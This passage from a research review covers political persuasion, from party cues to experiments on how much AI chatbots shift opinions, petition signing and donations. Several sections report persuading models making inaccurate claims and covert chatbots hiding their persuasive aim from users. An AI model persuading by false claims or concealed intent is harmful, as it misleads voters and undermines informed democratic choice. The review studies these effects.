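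Rival messages cancel out only if they are about equally strong and reach the same people at about the same time. In Druckman's health care experiment, people saw the two sides' arguments a month apart, and the later argument won unless they had kept reading about the first. A government that announces a plan in January and faces no organised opposition until June can gain a lasting advantage in the meantime, even if the opposition's case is just as good.

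An average can also stay the same while many people change their minds. Suppose 50 people in 100 would allow the rally. The free speech appeal wins over ten opponents and the safety appeal wins over ten supporters. Support is still 50, but 20 people have changed sides. These changes may be an improvement. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported in 2004 that people who heard both sides of an argument chose positions more in keeping with their own values than people who heard only one. If so, competition has helped people work out what they think, but it has not restored their original opinions.

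Druckman accepts that competition could limit manipulation, but that is different from restoring prior opinion. Even participants who read neither appeal had lived through years of political argument about free speech.

It is harder for a competing argument to persuade people after their own leader has taken the other side. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) put such arguments to the test in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, using 48 messages on 24 policy issues with 4,531 Democrats and Republicans. Participants saw Joe Biden's or Donald Trump's position, arguments and evidence against that position, both, or neither.

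Learning their leader's position moved people, often by more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked just as well on people who knew that their leader disagreed. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand describes the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence that people combined. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and got the same results, which makes an error in the analysis unlikely but doesn't test the finding on new people.

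When the effects of a leader's cue and an opposing argument add together, they rarely cancel out. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of a party's supporters favour a policy, their leader's backing adds 12 points and an opposing argument takes away 5. Support rises to 47%, or to 49.5% if only half of the supporters hear the argument. Competition therefore usually favours the stronger side. To bring support back to 40%, opponents would need an argument as powerful as the leader's cue and an audience as large as the leader's.

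The experiment is also hard to reconcile with Kalla and Broockman's explanation for the failure of late campaigning. They argue that party labels make other considerations irrelevant to many voters, but knowing their leader's position did not have this effect on participants in the 2023 study. Perhaps party loyalty blocks arguments about candidates but not about policies. Or perhaps voters have already heard the arguments by October, whereas many survey participants were reading them for the first time. Results from ballot measures don't show which explanation is right, because voters usually know less about ballot measures than about candidates and have more left to learn.

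Tappin and colleagues note that the leaders' positions in their study came without the supporting arguments that partisan media would normally supply. In real debates, people tend to hear a leader's position together with arguments for it, which gives the leader's side a further advantage. The version of Kunievsky's model with two rival elites comes closest to such debates, but the elites take turns and never have to answer each other directly.

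### What weakens a leader's cue

NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports on a study by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague, in which party cues had less influence on people who had clear information about what a policy involved. Asking participants to think harder had no measurable effect. The finding about information seems to conflict with the 2023 experiment. Cues didn't reduce the effect of arguments there, which implies that arguments didn't reduce the effect of cues either. The results may differ because a description of a policy tells people what they were using the cue to guess, while a one-sided argument just gives them another reason to weigh.

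Voters also care why their party holds a position. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which people followed their party much less when they learned that lobbyists or donors had influenced its decision. Evidence of lobbying gives a voter a reason to doubt that the party wants what she wants. Opponents and journalists can therefore weaken a leader's influence without winning the argument about the policy, if they can find such evidence and get it to the leader's supporters.

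Hearing the other party's position can also moderate people's views. *Updating amidst Disagreement* reports that people who knew their own party's view still took the other side's position into account when they could answer on a continuous scale. A question that allows only "for" or "against" could miss such a change, because someone who moves from strong to mild support would still answer "for".

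Most of these experiments state a leader's position in a sentence that participants can hardly miss, whereas everyday news mixes it with other details. In *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, Skytte (2025) tested cues as they appear in real reporting and found that most people barely changed their policy views. However, a single report gives people little exposure to a cue. Danish voters had weeks to hear about their party's reversal on early retirement, and some will have heard about it many times before the next interview.

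## Survey experiments with AI persuaders

Researchers have run large survey experiments to measure how far conversations with AI systems move political opinion. Someone who discusses a policy with an AI system for ten minutes gets far more exposure to one side's case than someone who skims a news report with a party cue in it. People in these conversations read several hundred words on a single subject, and they can object to points they find unconvincing and get an answer.

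In most of the experiments, researchers tell a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to argue for one position on a policy. A participant rates her agreement with the policy, often from 0 to 100, chats with the model by text, and then rates the policy again. A control group has no such conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 political positions and lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across combinations of model and instructions, the shift in opinion was 9.4 percentage points.

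That is much larger than the effect in the experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, where a presidential advertisement changed ratings of its target by 1.2 points. Part of the gap is probably due to the subject rather than the technology, since campaigns also find it easier to persuade people about policies than about candidates.

### Size, training and personal data

If only the largest models were persuasive, a few rich companies and governments would control most AI persuasion. Developers build a language model in two stages. They first pre-train it on a huge amount of text, which takes more computing power for larger models. They then post-train it to shape how it behaves in conversation.

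Across all the models, the effect on opinion rose by 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in pre-training compute. But Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relationship between a model's size and its effect on opinion among the models that companies had post-trained with their own undisclosed methods. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat its August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the two were probably the same size. That gain is larger than the 3.2 points that the researchers' trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

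The researchers also post-trained models for persuasion themselves. They trained a reward model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the reader's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify. One small open model went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models.

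A group with little money could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot, and AI companies' restrictions on their own models would not stop it. The companies still have an advantage, because outsiders can't inspect the post-training that produced the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

Personal data made much less difference. In some conversations the researchers gave the model the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in others they used a model trained on data that included people's age, gender and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. The comparison may understate the value of knowing one's audience, because even a model with no personal data could respond to what the participant wrote.

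### Conversations and single messages

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some participants a 200-word message to read instead of a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear gain of this kind. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with about 1,800 people each, one on immigration and one on the place of teachers' own political views in American classrooms. GPT-4 tried to move each participant away from her starting position in one of four ways:

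- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to what she had told the researchers about herself
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions and encouraged her to find her own reasons to change

All four methods moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. Neither customisation nor interaction clearly beat the generic message, although the experiments were large enough to detect differences of two points or more. Argyle and colleagues had expected the effects to grow in the order listed above. Many campaigners believe that a message works better when it fits the listener, and a theory in psychology holds that engaging actively with an argument, known as elaboration, can change people's minds further and for longer.

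The two teams agree that customisation adds little, and their disagreement about conversation may be smaller than it looks. In the UK experiments, a conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a message. If that ratio also held in the American experiments, a message with an effect of 2.6 points would correspond to a conversation with an effect of 3.9 points, and Argyle and colleagues could easily have missed a 1.3-point difference.

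### Candidates and a ballot measure

People's views of candidates in a national election should be harder to change than their views of policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They assigned each participant to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. Participants rated their preference between the two on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation, and they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

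| Election | Participants | Gap between people assigned to opposing AIs | Gap when the AIs had to avoid facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

These figures measure the difference between the effects of two AIs that argued for opposite sides. If both were equally effective, each moved its audience by half that amount, or about 1.4 points in the United States and five in Canada and Poland. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. Halving the shift makes its advantage over advertisements less certain, though the two effects were measured on different scales.

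The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. Canadians who talked to the AI arguing for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, were 9.8 percentage points more likely to choose him than those who talked to the AI arguing for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney. In the United States the gaps were about three points for Kamala Harris and two for Donald Trump. Opinions of the American candidates moved least, perhaps because both were exceptionally well known, but the three experiments also differed in other ways.

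The largest shifts were on a policy question, in an experiment that Lin and colleagues ran with about 500 people in Massachusetts before a vote on whether to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents who talked to an AI in favour of the measure ended up 14.8 points more supportive than strong opponents in the control group. Strong supporters who talked to an AI against it became 5.6 points less supportive. Among people with less extreme views, those who talked to the AI in favour ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to the AI against. The groups were small, with only 99 strong opponents, so the true effect on them could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

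A referee who reviewed *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) for *Nature* pointed out that someone who moves from 100 to 98 on the scale hasn't conceded much. The referee asked how many people had crossed the midpoint and so changed sides, which an average shift doesn't show.

### Against campaign advertisements

A fairer way to compare chatbots with advertisements is to assign similar people to one or the other in the same study. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tried this in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, as part of two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. Their earlier study, with an older model, had found chatbots about as persuasive as advertisements.

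In an August 2025 experiment, some participants were assigned to watch a 30–60 second video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others chatted with an AI that argued the same. The video raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI raised it by 20.3.

The experiment was also meant to compare the AI with an advertisement on raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, but a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used an estimate of the advertisement's effect from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjusted estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the AI. Only the immigration result therefore comes from randomly assigning people to an AI or an advertisement.

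The AI also had much more time to make its case. It wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, which would take about four minutes to say aloud at 150 words a minute. The experiment shows that a whole conversation can persuade more than a short advertisement, but an AI may not persuade more per minute of a voter's attention.

These effects look larger than those in the other studies partly because Chen and colleagues reported the share of participants who gave either of the two supportive answers on a five-point scale. If 20 people in 100 move from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree", the share in support rises by 20 percentage points. On a 0–100 scale, each of those people has moved by 25 points, so the average rises by only five.

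A November 2025 experiment tested newer models, which argued against each participant's existing view. Compared with a group that had no political conversation, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people on average across the issues, OpenAI's GPT-5 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 14.7% and xAI's Grok 4 11.8%. The models ranked in the same order on immigration and the minimum wage. All four were more successful at winning people over to the Democratic side than to the Republican side. This difference may reflect the participants more than the models, since the people who initially opposed a policy were different from those who initially favoured it.

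### Against debaters and canvassers

Human persuaders are a harder test than advertisements because they can answer questions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with five groups of human persuaders, using the same chat platform and ten UK policy issues. The 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders, were not told whether their chat partner was human. Those in the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

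The researchers tried to find skilled opponents for the AI and motivate them. They held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 members of the public competed to persuade strangers, and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues on which they expected to be most persuasive. The most successful persuaders in these two groups could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. A third group were professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations before the study.

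| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research and seven of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

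The AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters comes from pooling three experiments. The lead is 6.0 points when the debaters are compared only with the AI in their own experiment. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could be due to chance.

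In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This suggests that the AI outperformed champion debaters because it could say more in the time available, not because it judged people better or argued more skillfully. The rules of the experiment increased that advantage, since nobody could paste in prepared text and the humans couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Campaign staff with a good file of prepared answers might close some of the gap.

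But real AI systems need not write slowly, and they can hold many conversations at once. The canvassers in this study earned £140 an hour, so each 14-minute conversation cost more than £30 in wages. Kunievsky's model of elites who pay to move public opinion depends on that kind of cost. If an AI can do the same work at least as well for much less, the main change may be that campaigns can afford to talk to many more people, provided those people are willing to talk.

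### Facts, true and false

The speed result fits an explanation the same researchers had proposed a year earlier, that AI persuades by packing conversations with information. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence were the most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two approaches well regarded by psychologists and campaigners did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views. On average, each extra fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change.

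In the 2026 study, the unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed-down version about 12. Slowing it down mainly reduced how much people felt they had learned and how strong they found the arguments, with about half as much effect on how well understood they felt. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, humans and AI did not clearly differ in persuasiveness. Similarly, the AIs' effects in the Canadian and Polish experiments fell by more than half when they had to avoid facts.

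Other results don't fit so well. Chen and colleagues used the same information instructions and found no overall gain. The instructions helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. When another model rated the conversations, the use of sources and numbers was unrelated to opinion change. Suggestions for action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association with opinion change, perhaps because an AI suggests action once someone is already starting to agree. Chen and colleagues also argue that forbidding a model to use facts could make it worse at conversation in general, which would weaken the evidence from Canada and Poland. In the Argyle experiments, the motivational interviewer supplied no new arguments but moved opinion about as much as direct argument did.

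Information therefore seems to be a common route to persuasion, but an AI can persuade people without it. It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. In both cases, people are responding to reasons. But they may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The AI could then get the same result with a long list of weak or irrelevant points, which comes closer to bypassing their judgement.

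In the 2025 study, the AIs' claims tended to be less accurate when the AIs were more persuasive. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the information instructions, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who started out opposed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with roughly one inaccurate claim in the average conversation.

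The persuasion doesn't appear to depend on the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate and its effect on opinion did not rise. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But lies don't seem to be less compelling either. In the 2026 study, inaccurate claims were associated with as much opinion change as accurate ones, and people whose partner had made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that the partner had lied.

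In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the work by Lin and colleagues, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that AIs made substantially more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones in all three countries, although the researchers had told the AIs to be truthful. Voters on one side of an election could end up worse informed even if nobody planned it.

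### What is left months later

Much of the persuasive effect faded within a month. Participants in the 2025 study retained between 36% and 42% of the original effect a month after their conversations with GPT-4o. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on American voters lasted that long.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people who had discussed policies with an AI or a human five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect is small but hard to explain as inattention or politeness towards the researchers, since neither is likely to last for months.

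In the earlier formula, k is the fraction of the way that opinion moves towards the persuader's position. If people started at 50 on average and the AI argued for 100, k was about 0.26 straight after the conversation and 0.04 some months later. The first figure is about half the estimate for Danish Liberals after their party's switch. The second is at the bottom of the range for American voters who received a letter from their legislator, though those voters answered only a week after the letters arrived.

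The fading of a persuasive effect matters less if opinions only have to last until a vote, or if people have many such conversations, as regular chatbot users may. These experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, increase it, or persuade less each time as people got used to the arguments.

### From opinions to signatures

Leaders learn what the public wants from petitions, donations and votes as well as from polls. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. AI models tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. Signing meant entering a name and email address and agreeing to hear from the organisation behind the petition.

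Conversations lasted seven minutes on average and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with people who had talked to an AI about a non-political topic. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation an extra 8p on average from their bonus for taking part.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AIs that changed the most minds also collected the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Telling the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for the petition, but it had the smallest effect on signing of the eight strategies, at 16.2 points. The largest effect on signing,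 23.7 points, came from letting the AI combine all the strategies, which included asking people when and how they would act and getting them to make a series of small commitments.

These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 15 and eight cases, and a true value of around 0.5 would be compatible with both. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which leaves little variation for anything to correlate with. And because the correlations compare strategies rather than people, they don't rule out that someone who came to support a petition was more likely to sign it.

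The effects on opinion were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing were concentrated among those who did. This difference is a better clue to what happened. The American election experiment found a similar division. Trump and Harris supporters who talked to an AI arguing for their own candidate were about two points more likely to say they would vote than those who talked to one arguing for the opponent, while the effects on candidate preference came mostly from people who talked to an AI arguing for the candidate they opposed.

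Mobilising supporters poses a different problem for democratic control from changing minds. In Dahl's terms, it affects how citizens signify their preferences, not how they form them. If an organisation uses AI to collect 20,000 extra signatures from people who already agree with it, the signatures are genuine and nobody's opinion has changed, so k would be close to zero. But a government that judges public demand by the size of petitions will overestimate demand for that cause relative to others whose supporters nobody has approached.

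The study that tested debaters ended with an experiment on charitable giving, in which participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6p, and the AI increased it by 21.3p. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

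### What an assigned conversation can show

These experiments randomly assigned people to persuaders, so they give strong evidence that the conversations caused the changes. The control group also provides an estimate of prior opinion, which studies of public opinion usually lack. But this estimate is of opinion just before the conversation, after years of earlier campaigns on the same issues.

The results apply to people whom researchers paid to talk with a chatbot. One of the *Nature* referees suggested that someone willing to spend several minutes doing this may be more open to new arguments than most voters. If one voter in 20 had a conversation like those in the 2026 study, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.6 points that day, and by 0.1 points some months later. Field experiments, such as one that followed people for eight weeks, can test whether that many people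 would have these conversations unpaid.

Participants also heard only one side. Even in the election studies, where AIs argued for both candidates, each person talked to only one AI. If the same people talked to two equally persuasive AIs on opposite sides, the effects might cancel out, as they did with the strong appeals in Chong and Druckman's experiment.

Nearly all of these studies concern issues that were already in public debate. For their first set, Hackenburg and colleagues chose positions from existing polls that had moderate support, so that opinion had room to move in either direction. This makes sense for measuring persuasion, but it provides little evidence on whether AI could create a demand that hardly anyone had before, or determine which issues people care about. Leaders who shape opinion do both. The Danish prime minister used the New Year speech to put early retirement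 on the agenda as well as to take a side.

Some participants may nevertheless have been forming an opinion for the first time. A 0–100 scale records a number even for people who have never thought about the question, just as many Americans had never thought about the 2001 tax cuts. In the 2026 study, the AI outperformed human persuaders by seven points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. One would expect this difference if the AI was partly creating opinions where people had none, but it is indirect evidence.

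There is even less evidence about values. Most of the findings are consistent with a change in what people believed about a policy rather than in what they cared about. In the petition experiments, opinions changed most in the conditions where people felt they had learned most.

The Massachusetts experiment offers a rough test of whether AI can change people's values, because Lin and colleagues also asked about other drugs. Among people without extreme views, those who had heard the case for legalising psychedelics were 16.1 points more favourable to legalising them in general than those who had heard the case against. The gap was 8.9 points for legalising drugs overall, 5.3 for synthetic drugs and 2.6 for cannabis, and the cannabis gap could be due to chance. If the AI had changed how much people valued personal freedom, their attitudes to cannabis would probably have moved too, unless they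 had already made up their minds about it. It seems more likely that people formed new beliefs about psychedelics and applied them to similar drugs. To find out whether AI can change values, researchers would have to measure them directly before the conversation and long after it, and check whether people's views had also shifted on issues it didn't cover.

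## Whether AI persuasion works in everyday use

In most AI persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to have a conversation about politics. Someone who opens a chatbot at home usually wants help with something else. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can change political opinions under these more ordinary conditions.

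Kalla randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks:

- One group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade.
- Another group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

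Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with only two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If attitudes on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 30, the effects would be about 1 and 11 points. The 11-point effect is close to the average in the large UK survey experiments, so Kalla's participants don't seem to have been unusually hard to persuade.

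### How much persuasion people received

A covert chatbot of this kind can argue about a policy only with users who raise the subject, and the 0.034 is an average across everyone who had the chatbot, including any users who never did. If one user in ten raised it once, and the chatbot was then as persuasive as the open AI, the average effect would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. But if most users raised it every week, each covert argument must have had very little effect.

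The overall average does not show whether the arguments worked but rarely came up, or came up often and failed. In the first case, but not the second, the same chatbot could have much more influence on an issue that dominates the news.

Timing may also have affected the comparison. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade before Kalla measured attitudes. A covert argument in the second week had six weeks to wear off.

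The estimate for covert persuasion is also imprecise. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. With groups that size, chance alone could easily move the difference between two of them by 0.09 standard deviations in either direction, though adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce this. The true effect could therefore be zero or about three times the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be close to 0.36.

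Kalla's experiment lasted eight weeks, but people may use a chatbot for years. If the covert chatbot gained one percentage point every eight weeks and none of the effect faded, it would gain 6.5 points in a year. If only 40% of the accumulated effect survived each following eight weeks, the total would level off below two points. The experiment can't show which is closer to the truth, but the fading in other studies makes the lower figure more plausible.

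The chatbot also argued against what people already thought, which is harder than what many leaders try to do. A party often wants to keep its own supporters from wavering, or to win support for a proposal that few voters have heard of. People would probably resist a chatbot less if it agreed with them, and they might talk to it about politics more often. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a chatbot can reinforce existing opinions or shape opinions on new issues.

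### Persuading people and reaching them

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. How many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. An AI conversation that moves people by 12 points but reaches only one voter in 100 changes average opinion by 0.12 points. An advertisement that moves viewers by one point but reaches half of all voters changes it by 0.5 points.

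Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 what it would cost a campaign to reach and persuade a voter with a chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to one, at first unpaid and later for $1. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants. They assumed that each conversation would raise support by five percentage points, roughly the effect that remained about a month after the conversations in their survey experiment.

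| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot seems cheaper, but the result depends heavily on how much of its laboratory effect each method would keep in real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much YouTube advertisements would keep. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used 1% because field experiments often find that campaigns persuade hardly anyone, but they counted the chatbot's full laboratory effect.

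If the advertisements kept 14% of their effect, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, less than a sixth of the cost of the cheapest chatbot. They would cost less than every chatbot in the table even if they kept just over 2%. Newer AI models may be more persuasive than those Chen and colleagues used, but even with double the effect, the chatbot would still cost $24 or more per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since Prolific participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people they found through Meta.

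Campaigns may find it harder to get enough people to talk to a chatbot than to pay for the conversations. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. At the same prices, this would cost a little over $4 million, which a presidential campaign could easily afford.

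An AI company has an advantage over a party that has to pay for every conversation, because people already come to the company's chatbot. But Kalla's experiment suggests that having an audience isn't enough if its members seldom want to discuss the policy in question.

### Campaigns and voters in the 2026 midterms

Some American campaigns used AI to text voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Parsi said he was "personally pretty against AI" but saw the texts as another way to make voters feel that someone was listening. Campaigns give these systems approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. The systems can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some campaigns, try to change their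 minds.

Recording voters' concerns could make politicians more responsive. A candidate who learns that people are worried about their electricity bills can change his policy. But he can also use that information to find better words for the policy he already has, as Clinton's White House did with its polls on health care. Voters who text back their concerns can't tell which he will do.

In the one campaign for which results are available, 1.7% of targeted voters responded, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get replies from 1,700, of whom 170 to 340 would stay engaged for at least an hour. Even if support among those who replied rose by the five points that Chen and colleagues assumed, the campaign would gain only about 85 supporters.

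Campaigns spent far more on advertisements made with AI. Tadepalli puts the total at $187 million or more, about 90% of it from Republicans. This spending is weak evidence about the kind of persuasion that survey experiments measure, because a viewer can't question a video or object to it, however it was made. AI may help campaigns by making it cheap to produce many versions of an advertisement, so they can test them and show the best one, but this would only make the advertisements slightly better.

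Some voters also turned to AI themselves. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21% of American adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. These people choose the subject and want an answer, so getting their attention is not a problem, but a campaign does not control what the chatbot tells them.

Chatbots may also answer voters differently because they can remember earlier conversations. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a research centre at Princeton University, describes an audit of this effect in the last days before the midterms. In five states, 160 people put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated how far each answer favoured either party. Like the audit with simulated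 users, this one can't show what people went on to believe, but it is much closer to everyday use because it used real accounts.

### What voters think of AI outreach

Few people reply to AI campaign texts, perhaps because they object to discussing politics with a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to contact them. The description randomly varied whether the contact would come from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether it would give information or try to persuade.

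People in both countries judged outreach by AI more harshly than outreach by a human. On seven-point scales, they rated it about 0.6 points less acceptable and rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower. They also expected it to do less good, saw it as more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves, and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. But using AI made no detectable difference to whether they said they would take part.

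Attempts to persuade also bothered people, whoever made them, and raised the perceived threat to freedom by about 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 or 0.3 for the use of AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found no sign that combining persuasion and AI was especially objectionable, though they had expected it to be. In the UK, some of the penalties were smaller when the two were combined.

These are reactions to an imagined encounter. Average willingness to take part was 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in the UK, higher than a reply rate of 1.7% would suggest. People can easily ignore a text message even if they don't object to answering it, so the ratings are a better guide to what people think of the practice than to how many will respond. British participants who usually avoided political conversations reacted more favourably to AI, relative to a human, than other participants did, which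 suggests that AI could reach some voters whom canvassers miss.

If voters hold AI outreach against the organisation responsible, politicians have a reason to use it sparingly and to hide it. The penalty may matter less to an AI company that influences its users' opinions, because voters can't remove it from office.

### Labels, disclosures and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. The week before the requirement took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether such a notice protects people from persuasion. Its 1,500 UK participants talked to a chatbot about policies on which AI had been especially persuasive in earlier research. The chatbot was instructed to argue with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to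 persuade.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 |
| The AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

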